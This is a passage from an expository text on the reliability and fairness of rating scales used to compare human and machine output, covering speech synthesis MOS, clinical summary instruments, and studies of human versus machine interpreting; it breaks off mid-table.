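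Later studies have not settled how reliable scales from this family are. In *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, nine interpreters and nine bilinguals without interpreting experience rated transcripts on a six-point scale, and Fleiss's kappa was .096. That is very low, but plain kappa counts near misses as full disagreement. If one rater always scored a point below another, kappa would be zero or negative even though they ranked the outputs identically.

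Interpreting researchers traditionally counted omissions, substitutions, pauses and self-corrections. Scales with described points became an alternative in the 2000s, and those of Tiselius and Jieun Lee were among the early examples. By 2018, researchers had done little to test whether such scales had the advantages researchers assumed. Some of the newer scales suit speech better than Carroll's. *Descriptor-based analytic rating scales*, for example, has a separate column for fluency of delivery, which covers pauses, fillers and repairs. A scale designed for the task can still have gaps. In its completeness column, a score of 7 or 8 requires more than 80% of the original messages, and a 5 or 6 requires 60% to 70%, so an interpretation that conveys 75% fits neither.

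### A telephone scale for synthetic voices

Speech researchers have relied on a transferred scale far more heavily. The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of listeners' ratings, usually from 1 to 5. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets out the standard procedure in *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), a recommendation known as P.800 that concerns how well a connection transmits speech and is still in force. According to *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017), the test was designed for telephone networks, and the ITU also recommends it for computer-generated voices.

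When rating a telephone line, listeners judge how much the line has damaged normal speech, but a synthetic voice can have clean sound and still speak badly. Suppose someone asks which day the museum is closed, and the voice answers "The museum is closed on Monday" with the stress on "closed". The sentence sounds natural alone but wrong as an answer, so a rating of isolated sentences would miss the fault. Bailly, André and colleagues (2025), in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, add that the usual standard of comparison, a recording of a person reading aloud, lacks the adaptations speakers make for their listeners. They report that in a recent contest, ratings of isolated sentences could not distinguish the best synthetic voices from human recordings, but direct comparisons of the same sentences still exposed weaknesses.

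A system's score also depends on which other systems are in the test. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with a large test in which listeners had rated 187 systems, counting recordings of real speakers as systems. They had new listeners rate only the half with the highest scores, then did the same with the top quarter, eighth and sixteenth. The table shows how scores changed overall and for the 11 best systems, which were in every test.

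| Systems in the test | Largest fall from the original score | Pairs that differed significantly among the 11 best | Rank correlation with the original order of the 11 best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | | 2 of 55 | |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 | .83 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 | .68 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 | .63 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 | .31 |

In the original test, no listener gave a 1 to any sample from the 11 best systems. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many 1s. They were stretching the scale to fit what they heard, but only partly, because most of their ratings were still high.

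Some of the drop could be due to chance, since systems chosen for their high scores tend to score lower the second time. But each original average came from 304 ratings, so its standard error should be under a tenth of a point. The new listeners may also have been harsher, but that would have lowered every system's score by about the same amount. Instead, the systems near the bottom of each test lost the most, and one near the top gained 0.15.

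The smaller tests were better at finding differences, which is useful to someone choosing between good systems. Part of that gain may be statistical. A test of 187 systems has 17,391 pairs, and the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the more pairs a test had, the stronger the evidence needed to call any one pair different. Systems that changed places between tests had not differed significantly in the original test. A clear ranking can therefore carry over from one test to another, although the scores do not.

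A system's ratings can fall even when the system hasn't changed. Published scores for Tacotron 2, a program that turns text into speech, were 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these scores can't be validly compared because the tests used different listeners, sentences and settings, but being rated alongside better systems is one likely reason for the fall. Earlier researchers had rescored three systems from a 2013 contest alongside four modern ones. The old systems' scores dropped by a full point and their order stayed the same, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

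Pfafflin found the same effect with translated sentences in 1965, and it may also have affected Tiselius's study of interpreters' improvement over fifteen years. Some of Tiselius's raters judged the experienced interpreters on a speech that no beginner had interpreted, and she suspected that this made the raters stricter.

Carroll's proposal to mix permanent comparison sentences into every test would help if the sentences covered the whole range of quality. Suppose two reference voices score 4.5 and 3.5 in one test. In a second test with better competitors, they score 4.5 and 2.5, and a new voice scores 3.5. The new voice is halfway between the two references, so it would probably have scored about 4.0 in the first test. A researcher with only the weaker reference would see that its score had dropped by a point, add a point to the new voice's score and get 4.5, which is too high.

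Even with reference samples, scores depend on the other samples in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which every test included fixed good and bad references, and scores still changed with the proportion of good and bad samples among the rest. *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025) gave listeners samples in groups of five that varied in quality and let them compare the five before rating. Each sample is then rated alongside a similar range of quality, but this doesn't make the scores comparable with those of another study.

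*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) advises reviewers that mean opinion scores (MOS) from separate tests or papers cannot be meaningfully compared. Researchers who want to show that their system beats an earlier one should include both in the same listening test instead of quoting the earlier system's published score. They should also report the numbers of listeners, samples and ratings, the statistical test, the range and steps of the scale, and the question that listeners answered. The question matters because papers often call their results "naturalness" when listeners were asked about something else. The ITU's *Mean Opinion Score (MOS) interpretation and reporting* (2016) also lists the minimum information that should accompany a score. However, *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang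 and Lee, 2023) examined 80 papers from a major 2022 speech conference and found that many did not report how raters were recruited, instructed and paid.

Cooper and colleagues also recommend matching raters to the intended use. For example, language learners should rate a synthetic voice made for language learners. They accept that a rating of general naturalness is sometimes the wrong test and ask reviewers not to demand one automatically.

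### Rebuilding an instrument for clinical summaries

Raters using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score a doctor's note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Its developers tested it on notes written by clinicians, and other researchers then applied it to AI-written notes. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, Croxford and colleagues (2025) thought it unsuitable for summaries by language models, which can invent facts or leave out important ones. They rebuilt it as the PDSQI-9 and tested the new version.

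A panel of nine, including doctors, software developers and data scientists, worked in three rounds. They compared the old items with the known faults of machine summaries, then rewrote the definitions and scoring instructions, and finally had three senior doctors try the instrument until they agreed on the wording.

| What the panel did | Items |
|---|---|
| Removed, because other definitions now covered them | Up-to-date, consistent |
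| Added | Cited (the summary links its facts to the original notes), stigmatizing (whether the language stigmatises the patient) |
| Kept, with revised definitions | Accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized |

The old instrument used a five-point scale for everything. With the new one, raters give a yes-or-no answer for stigmatising language. They also record whether the notes contain information that needs to be combined, because a summary shouldn't be marked down for lacking synthesis when none was needed.

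For the test, three language models summarised the notes of 200 patients who were about to see a new doctor. To get both good and bad summaries, the researchers told the models to follow some rules and deliberately break others. Seven doctors trained on shared examples and then completed 779 evaluations. The table shows how well they agreed on each item.

| Item | One rater (alpha) | Panel average (intraclass correlation) |
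|---|---|---|
| Cited | .765 | .947 |
| Succinct | .663 | .911 |
| Thorough | .421 | .793 |
| Organized | .400 | .792 |
| Accurate | .394 | .791 |
| Useful | .348 | .751 |
| Synthesized | .308 | .611 |
| Comprehensible | .146 | .500 |
| All items together | .575 | .867 |

The overall intraclass correlation that Croxford and colleagues call strong (.87) and the overall alpha they call moderate (.575) describe the same agreement. Alpha is for one rater and the correlation is for the average of five, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts the first into the second. A hospital that has one doctor check each summary should expect the lower figure. Even that figure is too high for most of the items, because the overall alpha pools them and so counts differences between items as real variation. Only two of the eight items have an alpha above .575, and the alpha for accuracy, which matters most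 to patient safety, is .394.

A sound criterion can become less useful when a scale is reused for a different task. The comprehensibility item is useful for doctors' notes because some of them are hard to understand. In this test, no summary got a 1 and the median score was 5, even though the researchers had tried to make the models write incomprehensible text. With so little variation, raters could hardly agree on which summaries were clearer. The low alpha is therefore good evidence that a hospital would learn little from the item about this kind of output, but weak evidence that the definition is unclear.

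The study also reports a Cronbach's alpha of .879 and treats it as evidence that the items measure one underlying quality. Alpha is high when scores for several items rise and fall together. The study's own factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together, makes this interpretation doubtful. Its strongest factor accounts for 2.648 of a possible 8 units of variance. If both calculations used the same scores, alpha for eight items couldn't be higher than (8/7) × (1 − 1/2.648), or about .71. The .879 probably measures agreement between raters again. Even a high alpha for the items would not clearly be a good sign, because scores for qualities as different as organization and accuracy should not always rise and fall together.

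The validity evidence is broader than in most rating studies, but some of it comes from an easy test. Scores clearly separated the best summaries, written by a strong model with no instruction to make errors, from the worst, written by weaker models told to make them. Those instructions targeted the instrument's items, so the result shows that doctors notice planted faults, but not that the scores would separate two good systems. Summaries of longer notes scored lower for thoroughness, succinctness and organization, as the researchers expected, but the correlations were weak, between −.19 and −.31. Junior and senior doctors gave similar scores on the 48 summaries used to compare them.

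The doctors did not also score the summaries with the PDQI-9, so the study does not show how much the changes improved the instrument. The new version's overall reliability is close to that of the original, as Croxford and colleagues note, but that comparison means little because the texts in the two studies had different ranges of quality.

### Reuse or a new scale

A shared scale makes results from different tests comparable only if the tests also share some outputs. Researchers often reuse a scale to compare their results with earlier ones, but thousands of MOS scores on the same five points have turned out not to be comparable. Reusing a scale without shared outputs can mislead readers into comparing scores that they would not have compared if one study had used five points and another seven.

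A second argument for reuse is that an established scale has known properties. This is true of the wording, since earlier raters will have exposed many unclear definitions, but not of reliability. An alpha of .85 in an earlier study is a reason to try the scale, but researchers still have to calculate alpha for the new study.

Reusing a scale saves time and money. At the median times that Croxford and colleagues report, their doctors' 779 evaluations took about 140 hours, not counting the panel's three rounds or the training. Few research teams have the resources for that, and a scale written in an afternoon will probably be worse than a borrowed one. New scales also add to the confusion of terms that Howcroft and colleagues found.

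A new scale is worth developing when the old one does not cover faults that matter in the new task. The PDQI-9, for example, does not cover whether a summary cites its sources, and rater training would not fix that. If the definitions cover the faults but the scores bunch at one end, a different form of judgement, such as directly comparing two outputs, may be a better remedy than new wording.

Researchers can also keep the items that still apply and add others, as the PDSQI-9 panel did, and then measure how far the old and new scores agree. Suppose a clinic with three years of scores from an old instrument wants to switch. It has the same doctors rate 100 summaries with both instruments, some weeks apart, with half the doctors starting with the new one. The two sets of panel averages correlate at .65, with reliabilities of .80 and .75. Correcting for unreliability gives .65/√(.80 × .75),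 or about .84, so the two instruments share roughly 70% of their true variance. That is too little to treat the scores as interchangeable, so the clinic should start a new series.

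## Why one scale may not measure people and machines alike

Checking whether a scale measures people and machines alike is harder than checking a change of scale. A clinic that switches scales can rate the same summaries with both, but in a comparison of people with machines, the scale stays the same and only the source of the output changes. Fantinuoli and Prandi faced this problem in 2021, when they adapted Tiselius's scales.

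### Five speeches, five interpreters and one machine

Fantinuoli and Prandi wanted to know how well a machine would serve an audience that would otherwise listen to an interpreter, so they used interpreting from real events. They took a random two-minute extract from each of five English talks from two Italian series, the Festival dell'economia and the Meeting di Rimini. The topics were economics, bitcoin, artificial intelligence, green growth and medicine. Four speakers talked freely and one read aloud. A different professional had interpreted each talk into Italian.

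The machine was Azure Speech Translation, a commercial Microsoft service that recognised the spoken words and then translated them into written Italian. Fantinuoli and Prandi transcribed the interpreters' Italian so that raters could read both versions, and divided each speech into 16 to 20 segments. They also simplified Tiselius's scales and reworded them to suit both kinds of output. Six raters with a background in interpreting and translation used the new six-point scales. For each speech, they first scored the intelligibility of both versions without the original, then compared each version with the original and scored its informativeness, meaning how much of the content it kept.

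| | Interpreters | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility, average score | 84.84% | 73.49% |
| Informativeness, average score | 72.82% | 74.63% |
| Intelligibility, alpha | .442 | .658 |
| Informativeness, alpha | .607 | .676 |

The percentages are shares of the highest possible total. If the scales ran from 1 to 6, the interpreters led by about 0.68 of a point on intelligibility and the machine by about 0.11 on informativeness. Fantinuoli and Prandi report no significance test, and five speeches are too few for a convincing one. If the machine and the interpreters were equally good, one side or the other would still win all five by chance one time in 16. Each speech also had only one interpreter, so a low score could mean a weak interpreter or a hard speech. Fantinuoli and Prandi warned against generalising from so small a sample.

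Machine interpreting has changed a great deal since 2021, so the averages are poor evidence about current systems. It is still worth asking why the same raters agreed less about people than about a machine. Three of the four alphas are below the usual minimum of .667, and the fourth is barely above it.

Fantinuoli and Prandi thought the scale points were not defined clearly enough to guide raters and that the evaluation needed more dimensions. It left out latency, for example, which is the delay before a translation appears. The machine also kept revising its text as it received more of the speech, but the raters saw only the final version.

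Leaving out a dimension can lower agreement if raters notice that quality anyway and let it affect different scores. Latency can't have had this effect, because the transcripts didn't show it. Measuring latency would make the comparison more relevant to a live audience, but it wouldn't help raters agree on whether a sentence is intelligible.

### Why raters agreed less about the interpreters

Unclear definitions may explain why all the alphas were low. They don't easily explain why the alphas were lower for the interpreters than for the machine, since the same six people used the same definitions to rate both. To explain that difference, the definitions would have to be harder to apply to interpreters.

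Fantinuoli and Prandi list the loss of intonation in transcripts as a weakness of their method, and it could have lowered agreement between raters as well as the interpreters' scores. One interpreter's sentence reads, in English, "because in 2009 we have a peak, moment of the financial crisis". An audience would probably hear from the interpreter's voice that the last part is an aside, but a rater with a transcript has to decide whether it is an aside or bad grammar. The machine's Italian had no intonation to lose because it was written text from the start.

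A restricted range of scores may also explain the interpreters' lower alpha. Their intelligibility scores averaged about 5.1 out of 6, so many segments must have scored near the top. However, Fantinuoli and Prandi report that scores varied more across the five speeches for the interpreters than for the machine, on both scales. If they calculated alpha from segments, though, the machine's scores could have varied less from speech to speech and still varied more overall.

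Suppose that the variances for intelligibility were as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Source of variance | Interpreters | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between speeches | .16 | .01 |
| Differences between segments of the same speech | .30 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement between raters | .55 | .55 |
| Approximate alpha | .46 | .65 |

The raters are equally consistent with both kinds of output, and the interpreters vary more between speeches, yet the alphas are close to the real ones. The machine's output plausibly varies more between segments than the interpreters' does. In the talk about bitcoin, it rendered "ICOs", a way of raising money by selling digital tokens, as *devoti ghiacciati*, or "iced pious". Almost everyone would give a mistake like that a low score, and a few such segments among good ones raise alpha. Carroll's machine translations also varied much more from sentence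 to sentence than the human ones.

A third possible cause is that raters had no rule for things that interpreters leave out or generalise on purpose. This should matter most for informativeness, because raters scored intelligibility without seeing the original and so couldn't tell what was missing. But the difference between the interpreters' alpha and the machine's was only .07 for informativeness, compared with .22 for intelligibility. If Fantinuoli and Prandi calculated alpha from all of the roughly 90 segments, chance could easily produce a difference of .07 but would be unlikely to produce one of .22. The missing rule therefore can't be the main reason raters agreed less about the interpreters' intelligibility. It may still have affected the informativeness scores, because raters can agree with each other while all penalising the same harmless omission.

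The published figures don't show which explanation is right. The paper gives averages, standard deviations and alphas, but not the raters' scores for each segment, and it does not specify whether alpha is for segments or for whole speeches. With the segment scores, a researcher could calculate the average squared difference between raters for each kind of output. If it were the same for both, restricted range would be the likely explanation. If it were larger for the interpreters, the raters did find them harder to judge, and the raters' written reasons could help show whether the cause was the wording, the transcripts or the omissions.

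### Whether an omission should cost points

An interpreter listens and speaks at the same time, so time spent on one detail can make them miss the next sentence. Interpreters leave out less important details to protect the main message, which is called strategic omission, and they generalise by replacing several details with one broader statement. One speaker in Fantinuoli and Prandi's study said "we've not spent enough energy, time, and money in protecting our healthcare workers". The machine kept all three nouns, while the interpreter said roughly "So, we really have to do more to protect our healthcare workers."

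Fantinuoli and Prandi think the interpreter conveyed the same key message, though less precisely. Their view is reasonable if the audience mainly needs to know what the speaker wants. But the speaker also admitted a past failure, and the interpreter turned the admission into a call for action. A journalist in the audience might have cared more about the admission.

The sentence about 2009 raises similar difficulties. The speaker described a spike in the number of people looking for a phrase. The interpreter left out the people looking for it and added the financial crisis, which the speaker had only implied by giving the year. If the audience already knew what the spike measured, they lost nothing and gained an explanation, but otherwise they heard about a peak without learning what had peaked. A rater who judges the segment alone can't tell whether the audience knew. The machine kept the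 clause but replaced "where" with "or", so a rater must also decide whether a small mistake is worse than a missing clause.

A rater usually can't tell whether an omission was deliberate. Fantinuoli and Prandi note that such changes may be a strategy to help the audience or an emergency measure when a speech is too fast. The transcript may look the same either way, so a rule that excused only deliberate omissions would make raters guess. It would also favour people, because the system Fantinuoli and Prandi tested made no such choices. Judging an omission by what the listener loses avoids both problems.

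Wein and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Effective Evaluation of Simultaneous Interpretation*, argue that an evaluation should not penalise summarising if no meaning is lost, because interpreters have to summarise to keep up. They compared professional interpretations of Italian speeches in the European Parliament with Google's translations of transcripts of the same speeches, so the program did not have to recognise speech or work under time pressure. Two fluent English speakers rated 590 sentences of each kind for adequacy from 1 to 4, with a human translation for comparison.

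Raters gave a 4 to a sentence that conveyed all the meaning and nuance of the original, and a 3 to one that conveyed most of it. The instructions let raters give a 3 when the missing content was not essential. This rule should improve agreement, but a harmless omission still loses a point. An interpreter who drops a minor detail gets a 3, while a program that keeps it can get a 4. The interpreters fell short of full adequacy in 350 sentences and averaged 3.17, while the program fell short in 133 and averaged 3.75.

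The rule explains only part of that gap. In one sentence, a "turning point" in negotiations became "crossroads", which is a mistake rather than a summary. Wein and colleagues concluded that the interpretations had too many errors to serve as reference translations.

To test whether automatic scorers penalise summarising, Wein and colleagues had a language model summarise the machine translations and scored both versions with MetricX, a program trained on human ratings. The average score fell from .735 to .682, and to .546 for summaries no more than a quarter as long as the human translation. They concede that they could not guarantee that the summaries kept all the information. The shortest ones almost certainly lost some, so part of the penalty was probably deserved.

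An example from Wein and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge whether anything was lost. A speaker blamed politicians and organised crime in Campania for a waste crisis in Naples, arguing that waste collection in Veneto had worked well for years. The interpreter kept the accusation but dropped the comparison with Veneto. The researchers call this summarising, but the comparison was the speaker's evidence, and a listener who wanted to answer the accusation would have needed it.

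Some interpreters think they owe listeners the full content. Kurz (2001), in *Conference Interpreting*, quotes Déjean le Féal's standard that listeners should receive the "same cognitive content" as the speaker's own audience. The best argument for this standard is that people who need an interpreter often can't tell what is missing, so they can't object when the interpreter misjudges what matters to them. But an interpreter who tries to keep every detail of a dense speech may lose something more important.

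Surveys of listeners don't settle whether interpreters should give full detail or focus on essentials. According to Kurz, a survey by Moser with 201 interviews at 84 meetings found that people at almost every type of conference preferred a focus on essentials to completeness. But the 57 Polish users of interpreting whom Kopczynski surveyed put detailed content and precise terminology first. Andres asked 49 potential users about interpreters who speak after the speaker has paused. Completeness was important or very important to 96%, and 75% wanted the interpreter to focus on essentials, so at least 71% wanted both. A questionnaire that lets people choose both can't show how many points to deduct for a missing detail.

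The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, describe a study in which everyone at a philosophy conference put fidelity to the speaker's meaning first, but no two people agreed on what fidelity was. In another study, people asked about interpreting in general wanted an uninvolved interpreter who only passed on information, but when asked about the event they were attending, they wanted the interpreter to explain unfamiliar terms and clear up misunderstandings. Downie and Moorkens conclude that researchers must judge quality in its setting.

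A practical solution is to decide what the audience needs before rating starts, and to score the main message and the details separately. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) similarly counts major and minor omissions separately. Suppose an interpreter gets a 6 for the main message and a 3 for the details, while a machine gets a 4 and a 6. With equal weights, the machine scores higher, 5.0 to 4.5. If the main message counts twice as much, the interpreter scores higher, 5.0 to 4.7. With a single informativeness scale, each rater would have to decide how much weight to give the main message.

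### Measurement invariance

Omission is one reason why equally good work by a person and a machine might get different scores. Measurement invariance is the condition that it doesn't. A simple model of a score is

*X* = *a* + *bQ* + *E*

A simple model of a rating is score = *a* + *bQ* + *E*, where *Q* is the true quality of the output and *E* is random error. The intercept *a* sets the general level of the scores, and the loading *b* is how much the score rises when quality rises by one point. Measurement invariance requires the model to be the same for interpreters and machines.

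Suppose interpreters and a machine both produce output with a true quality of 4, and the loading is 0.8 for both. The intercept is 1.0 for interpreters but 0.5 for the machine, perhaps because raters recognise its style and mark it down. The interpreters' expected score is 1.0 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, and the machine's is 0.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.7. Comparing the averages would wrongly suggest that the interpreters were better. The machine would need a true quality of about 4.6 to get the same expected score as the interpreters.

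Loadings can differ too. Suppose the machine's loading is only 0.4, because its smooth wording hides its mistakes, and its intercept is 2.6. The table shows the expected scores in each case.

| True quality | Interpreters | Machine with a lower intercept | Machine with a lower loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

If the machine's intercept is half a point lower, its output always scores half a point below human output of the same quality. If its loading is lower, bad machine output scores too high and very good machine output scores too low. A researcher who found the scale fair at a quality of 4 could then still draw the wrong conclusion about a better or worse system.

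Researchers who compare survey answers between countries distinguish three levels of invariance, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains. Each level adds a condition and allows more comparisons.

| Level | What must be the same for both groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which quality | Only the general structure of the answers |
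| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the quality is related to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

In interpreting studies, configural invariance might mean that ratings of grammar, word choice and clarity all reflect intelligibility, whether a person or a machine produced the text. If metric invariance also holds, a researcher could test whether fast speech reduces intelligibility more for machines than for interpreters. Concluding that interpreters are more intelligible on average also requires scalar invariance.

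The usual test fits the same model to both groups, makes the loadings equal across them, then the intercepts as well, and checks how much the fit worsens at each step. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* (2026) did this with questionnaires in Turkish and English. Its measure of fit has a maximum of 1, and a drop of less than .01 counts as acceptable. Making the loadings equal lowered it by at most .007, but making the intercepts equal as well lowered it by .023 to .061. The study could therefore compare how the qualities were related in the two groups, but had to be cautious about comparing their averages.

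Fantinuoli and Prandi's ratings don't allow this test, because they had only one scale for each quality. With a single score, the difference between two averages is

(*a*<sub>H</sub> − *a*<sub>M</sub>) + *b*(*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *Q*<sub>M</sub>)

if the loadings are equal, where H stands for the interpreters and M for the machine. The ratings give only the total. The interpreters' lead of 0.68 on intelligibility could be entirely real, or raters could have given machine text half a point less than it deserved. The machine's lead of 0.11 on informativeness is so small that a slight difference between the intercepts could have created or hidden it. Extra scales would allow the test, but only outside evidence such as a comprehension test would catch a prejudice that lowered every score for machine text by a similar amount, because the model would treat that as lower quality.

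The low alphas for interpreters do not by themselves show that the scale is unfair. William Meredith's strict 1993 definition of invariance requires output of equal quality to have the same distribution of scores, including the same amount of random error. If raters are less consistent about interpreters, the scale fails this definition, but random errors cancel out in the averages, so comparing them can still be fair.

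### The dispute over human tests for AI

Researchers disagree about a similar problem with tests that AI systems take themselves. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to treating a language model's results on intelligence tests, examinations or personality questionnaires as evidence of human-like traits. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and weight questions using the answers of a particular population, so the scores may mean something different for another kind of test-taker.

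Sühr, Dorner and colleagues use a personality questionnaire as their main example. It asks people how far they agree that they are inventive. In a sample of 470 people, answers to this question had a loading of .60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variance. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4, a 2023 model, 100 times, the loading was .25, so the trait accounted for only about 6% of the variance.

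This evidence is weaker than it looks because the loadings are standardised, so they depend on how much the trait varies in the sample. A hundred runs of one model probably differ much less in open-mindedness than 470 people do. If the trait's variance were about an eighth as large among the runs, and the question worked exactly as it does for people, the loading would still fall from .60 to about .25. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also report that invariance failed when researchers made the answers vary more, for example by giving the model different personas. Low variance in the trait explains that result less easily.

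Zhuang, Liu and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025, that AI research should borrow more from human testing. Benchmarks, the standard collections of test questions for AI, usually count every question equally, although some are easy to guess or have a wrong answer key. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues prefer item response theory, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

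*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−*d*(*θ* − *h*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *h* the question's difficulty, *d* how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and *c* the chance that a very weak test-taker guesses correctly. On a four-option question with *c* = .25 and *d* = 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly about 63% of the time, and one whose ability is a point above it about 80% of the time.

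These estimates can make tests shorter, because an adaptive test can choose each new question so that its difficulty is close to the test-taker's estimated ability. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues cite a study that accurately estimated models' scores on MMLU, a much larger benchmark, from 100 selected questions. The method can also expose mistakes in a test. In one reading test, researchers found a question that weaker systems answered correctly more often than stronger ones. The question was why demand for rentals had decreased, but the answer key gave a reason that demand for better housing had increased.

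The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues object to giving machines a test designed for people and interpreting the scores in the same way. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues mainly want to borrow the statistical method and use AI systems' answers to estimate how difficult each question is. The two groups still disagree about whether general abilities such as intelligence are the right thing to measure in a machine. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues also doubt that anyone has defined the population of models, since thousands of public models derive from a few originals. Without a defined population, a score of "one standard deviation above average" has no clear meaning.

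The strongest objection to using human tests on machines, that a machine may have no personality to measure, mostly doesn't apply when people rate output. A machine's sentences can be clear or unclear to a reader in the same sense as a person's, so raters who score intelligibility don't need to assume anything about the mind that produced the text.

A scale still needs to be tested again on new material. Fantinuoli and Prandi's rewording could make the scale suit both human and machine output, but only new evidence can show whether it did. Carroll's permanent comparison sentences would need to include both, because sentences from one source can't show whether raters treat the other differently.

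Raters add a source of bias that a multiple-choice test doesn't have, because they may score a sentence differently if they suspect that a machine wrote it. The intercept then depends on what the raters believe as well as on the text. A multiple-choice test can also be unfair, for example if a question relies on experience that only people have, but rewriting that question could fix the problem, whereas a rater's suspicion can affect every score.

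The objection about human traits also applies when someone uses ratings of output to draw conclusions about the interpreter or the machine. Suppose both score 5 on a two-minute extract. An organiser can reasonably expect the interpreter to cope when a speaker changes the subject or two people talk at once, because professionals who do well on one speech have usually learned to handle both. The same score is no reason to expect this of the machine, which may have different strengths and weaknesses, so the organiser would have to test it in those situations.

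## Designing a comparison of people and machines

To find out whether a machine handles live discussion as well as it handles prepared speeches, an organiser has to test it on both. Ding ran such a test in 2026, in which five commercial systems and 26 interpreters interpreted the same four English texts into Chinese.

### Five systems, 26 interpreters and four texts

The texts came from two recordings, which Ding slowed by 10%. One was a prepared speech about artificial intelligence by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. The other was a *Wall Street Journal* interview on the same subject with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Ding cut each recording into two consecutive texts of about seven minutes. Texts 1 and 2 come from the speech, and Texts 3 and 4 come from the interview.

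Fourteen of the interpreters were professionals with about ten years' experience on average, and 12 were graduate students. Each of them interpreted all four texts. Because Ding had 26 interpretations of each text, where Fantinuoli and Prandi had one, she could tell a weak interpreter from a hard speech. The systems were Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao, which Ding labels A to E in random order. Each system processed each text once, so the study can't show how much a system's output would change on another run.

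Some conditions favoured the machines. Both speakers have standard native accents, and the interpreters learned the topic only when they arrived. Interpreters usually prepare, and Lu and Fantinuoli (2025), in *Machine and Computer-assisted Interpreting*, describe software that helps them compile glossaries beforehand. Another condition favoured the interpreters, as half of them on each text could see a live transcript of the speech. Ding counted their performances with the rest, because an interpreter with a transcript still decides what to say.

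Two raters divided each text into about 25 segments, each with one key message and its supporting detail. A major error distorts or loses the key message, while a minor error makes the segment less precise. Five minor errors count as one major error, and lower scores are better. This gave the raters a rule for omissions, which Fantinuoli and Prandi's raters lacked. Dropping one item from a list is a minor error if the interpreter keeps the point of the list and a major error if the point is lost, whether or not the omission was deliberate.

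To rate the quality of the Chinese, Ding adapted the six-band scale that Lee had written for interpreters. Lee's lowest band, worth 40 points in Ding's version, is for poor language with inappropriate expressions, but some machine output was worse than that. System D, for example, turned a sentence about Google's Sycamore quantum computer into Chinese that means "think about how Google became a towering tree". Ding therefore added a band worth 30 points for largely unintelligible output, so that raters would not have to give it the same score as poor Chinese. The new band made little difference, because only one of the 20 machine outputs got a 30, and it would have come last on its text with a 40 as well.

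Another change to Lee's scale probably lowered the machines' scores more. Lee treated repetitions and false starts as part of delivery, but Ding lowered the language score when an output copied them from the speaker. Amodei hesitated far more than Sunak, and most of the systems reproduced Amodei's "I think, I think, you know" in Chinese. The penalty is reasonable, because the copied hesitations make the text harder to follow. But Ding left delivery out, so interpreters' own pauses did not lower their scores.

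Ding had a good reason to leave it out, since three of the five systems produced only text. The choice treats interpreters and machines alike, but the scores don't account for an interpreter's tiring voice or for a machine's delay and captions that keep changing. The organiser therefore can't use the scores to determine which of the two an audience would prefer.

The two raters had scored the interpreters from recordings but could score the machines only from text. To check whether this difference affected the scores, Ding had them rescore 20 of the human performances, five for each text, from transcripts. The language scores hardly changed and the error scores stayed close, although the counts for particular kinds of error varied. This is reassuring, but the raters may have remembered the performances, and the paper gives no figures for the differences.

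Ding was one of the two raters. The other did not help collect the data, but both knew some of the interpreters. Before the main scoring, they separately rated five performances, and their intraclass correlation was .970 for meaning and .926 for language quality. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only five performances, and the 95% interval for language quality runs from .270 to .992.

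The lower end is that low partly because Ding reports the absolute-agreement version of the coefficient. The same data give an interval of about .68 to .996 for the consistency version, which is more relevant here because the two raters went on to decide every score jointly. A more serious weakness is that all five performances were by people. Nobody measured how well the raters agreed about machine output, and Fantinuoli and Prandi's raters had agreed to quite different extents about people and machines.

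Scoring by consensus also has drawbacks. One rater marked the errors while the other followed along and stopped to discuss any mark that seemed wrong. This catches slips, but people are reluctant to remove existing marks, as Riley and colleagues found when they planted false ones. Consensus leaves only one score for each output, so nobody can later check whether the raters disagreed more about the machines' output than about the people's. It would have been safer for two raters from outside the study to score everything separately and save their scores before any discussion.

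### Strong on the speech, weak on the interview

System B made the fewest errors on the speech. The table shows its error scores beside the interpreters' averages.

| Text | System B | Professionals | Students | Interpreters with a worse score than B (of 26) | Professionals with a worse score than B (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, speech | 7.0 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 22 | 10 |
| 2, speech | 7.0 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 21 | 9 |
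| 3, interview | 14.4 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 3 | 1 |
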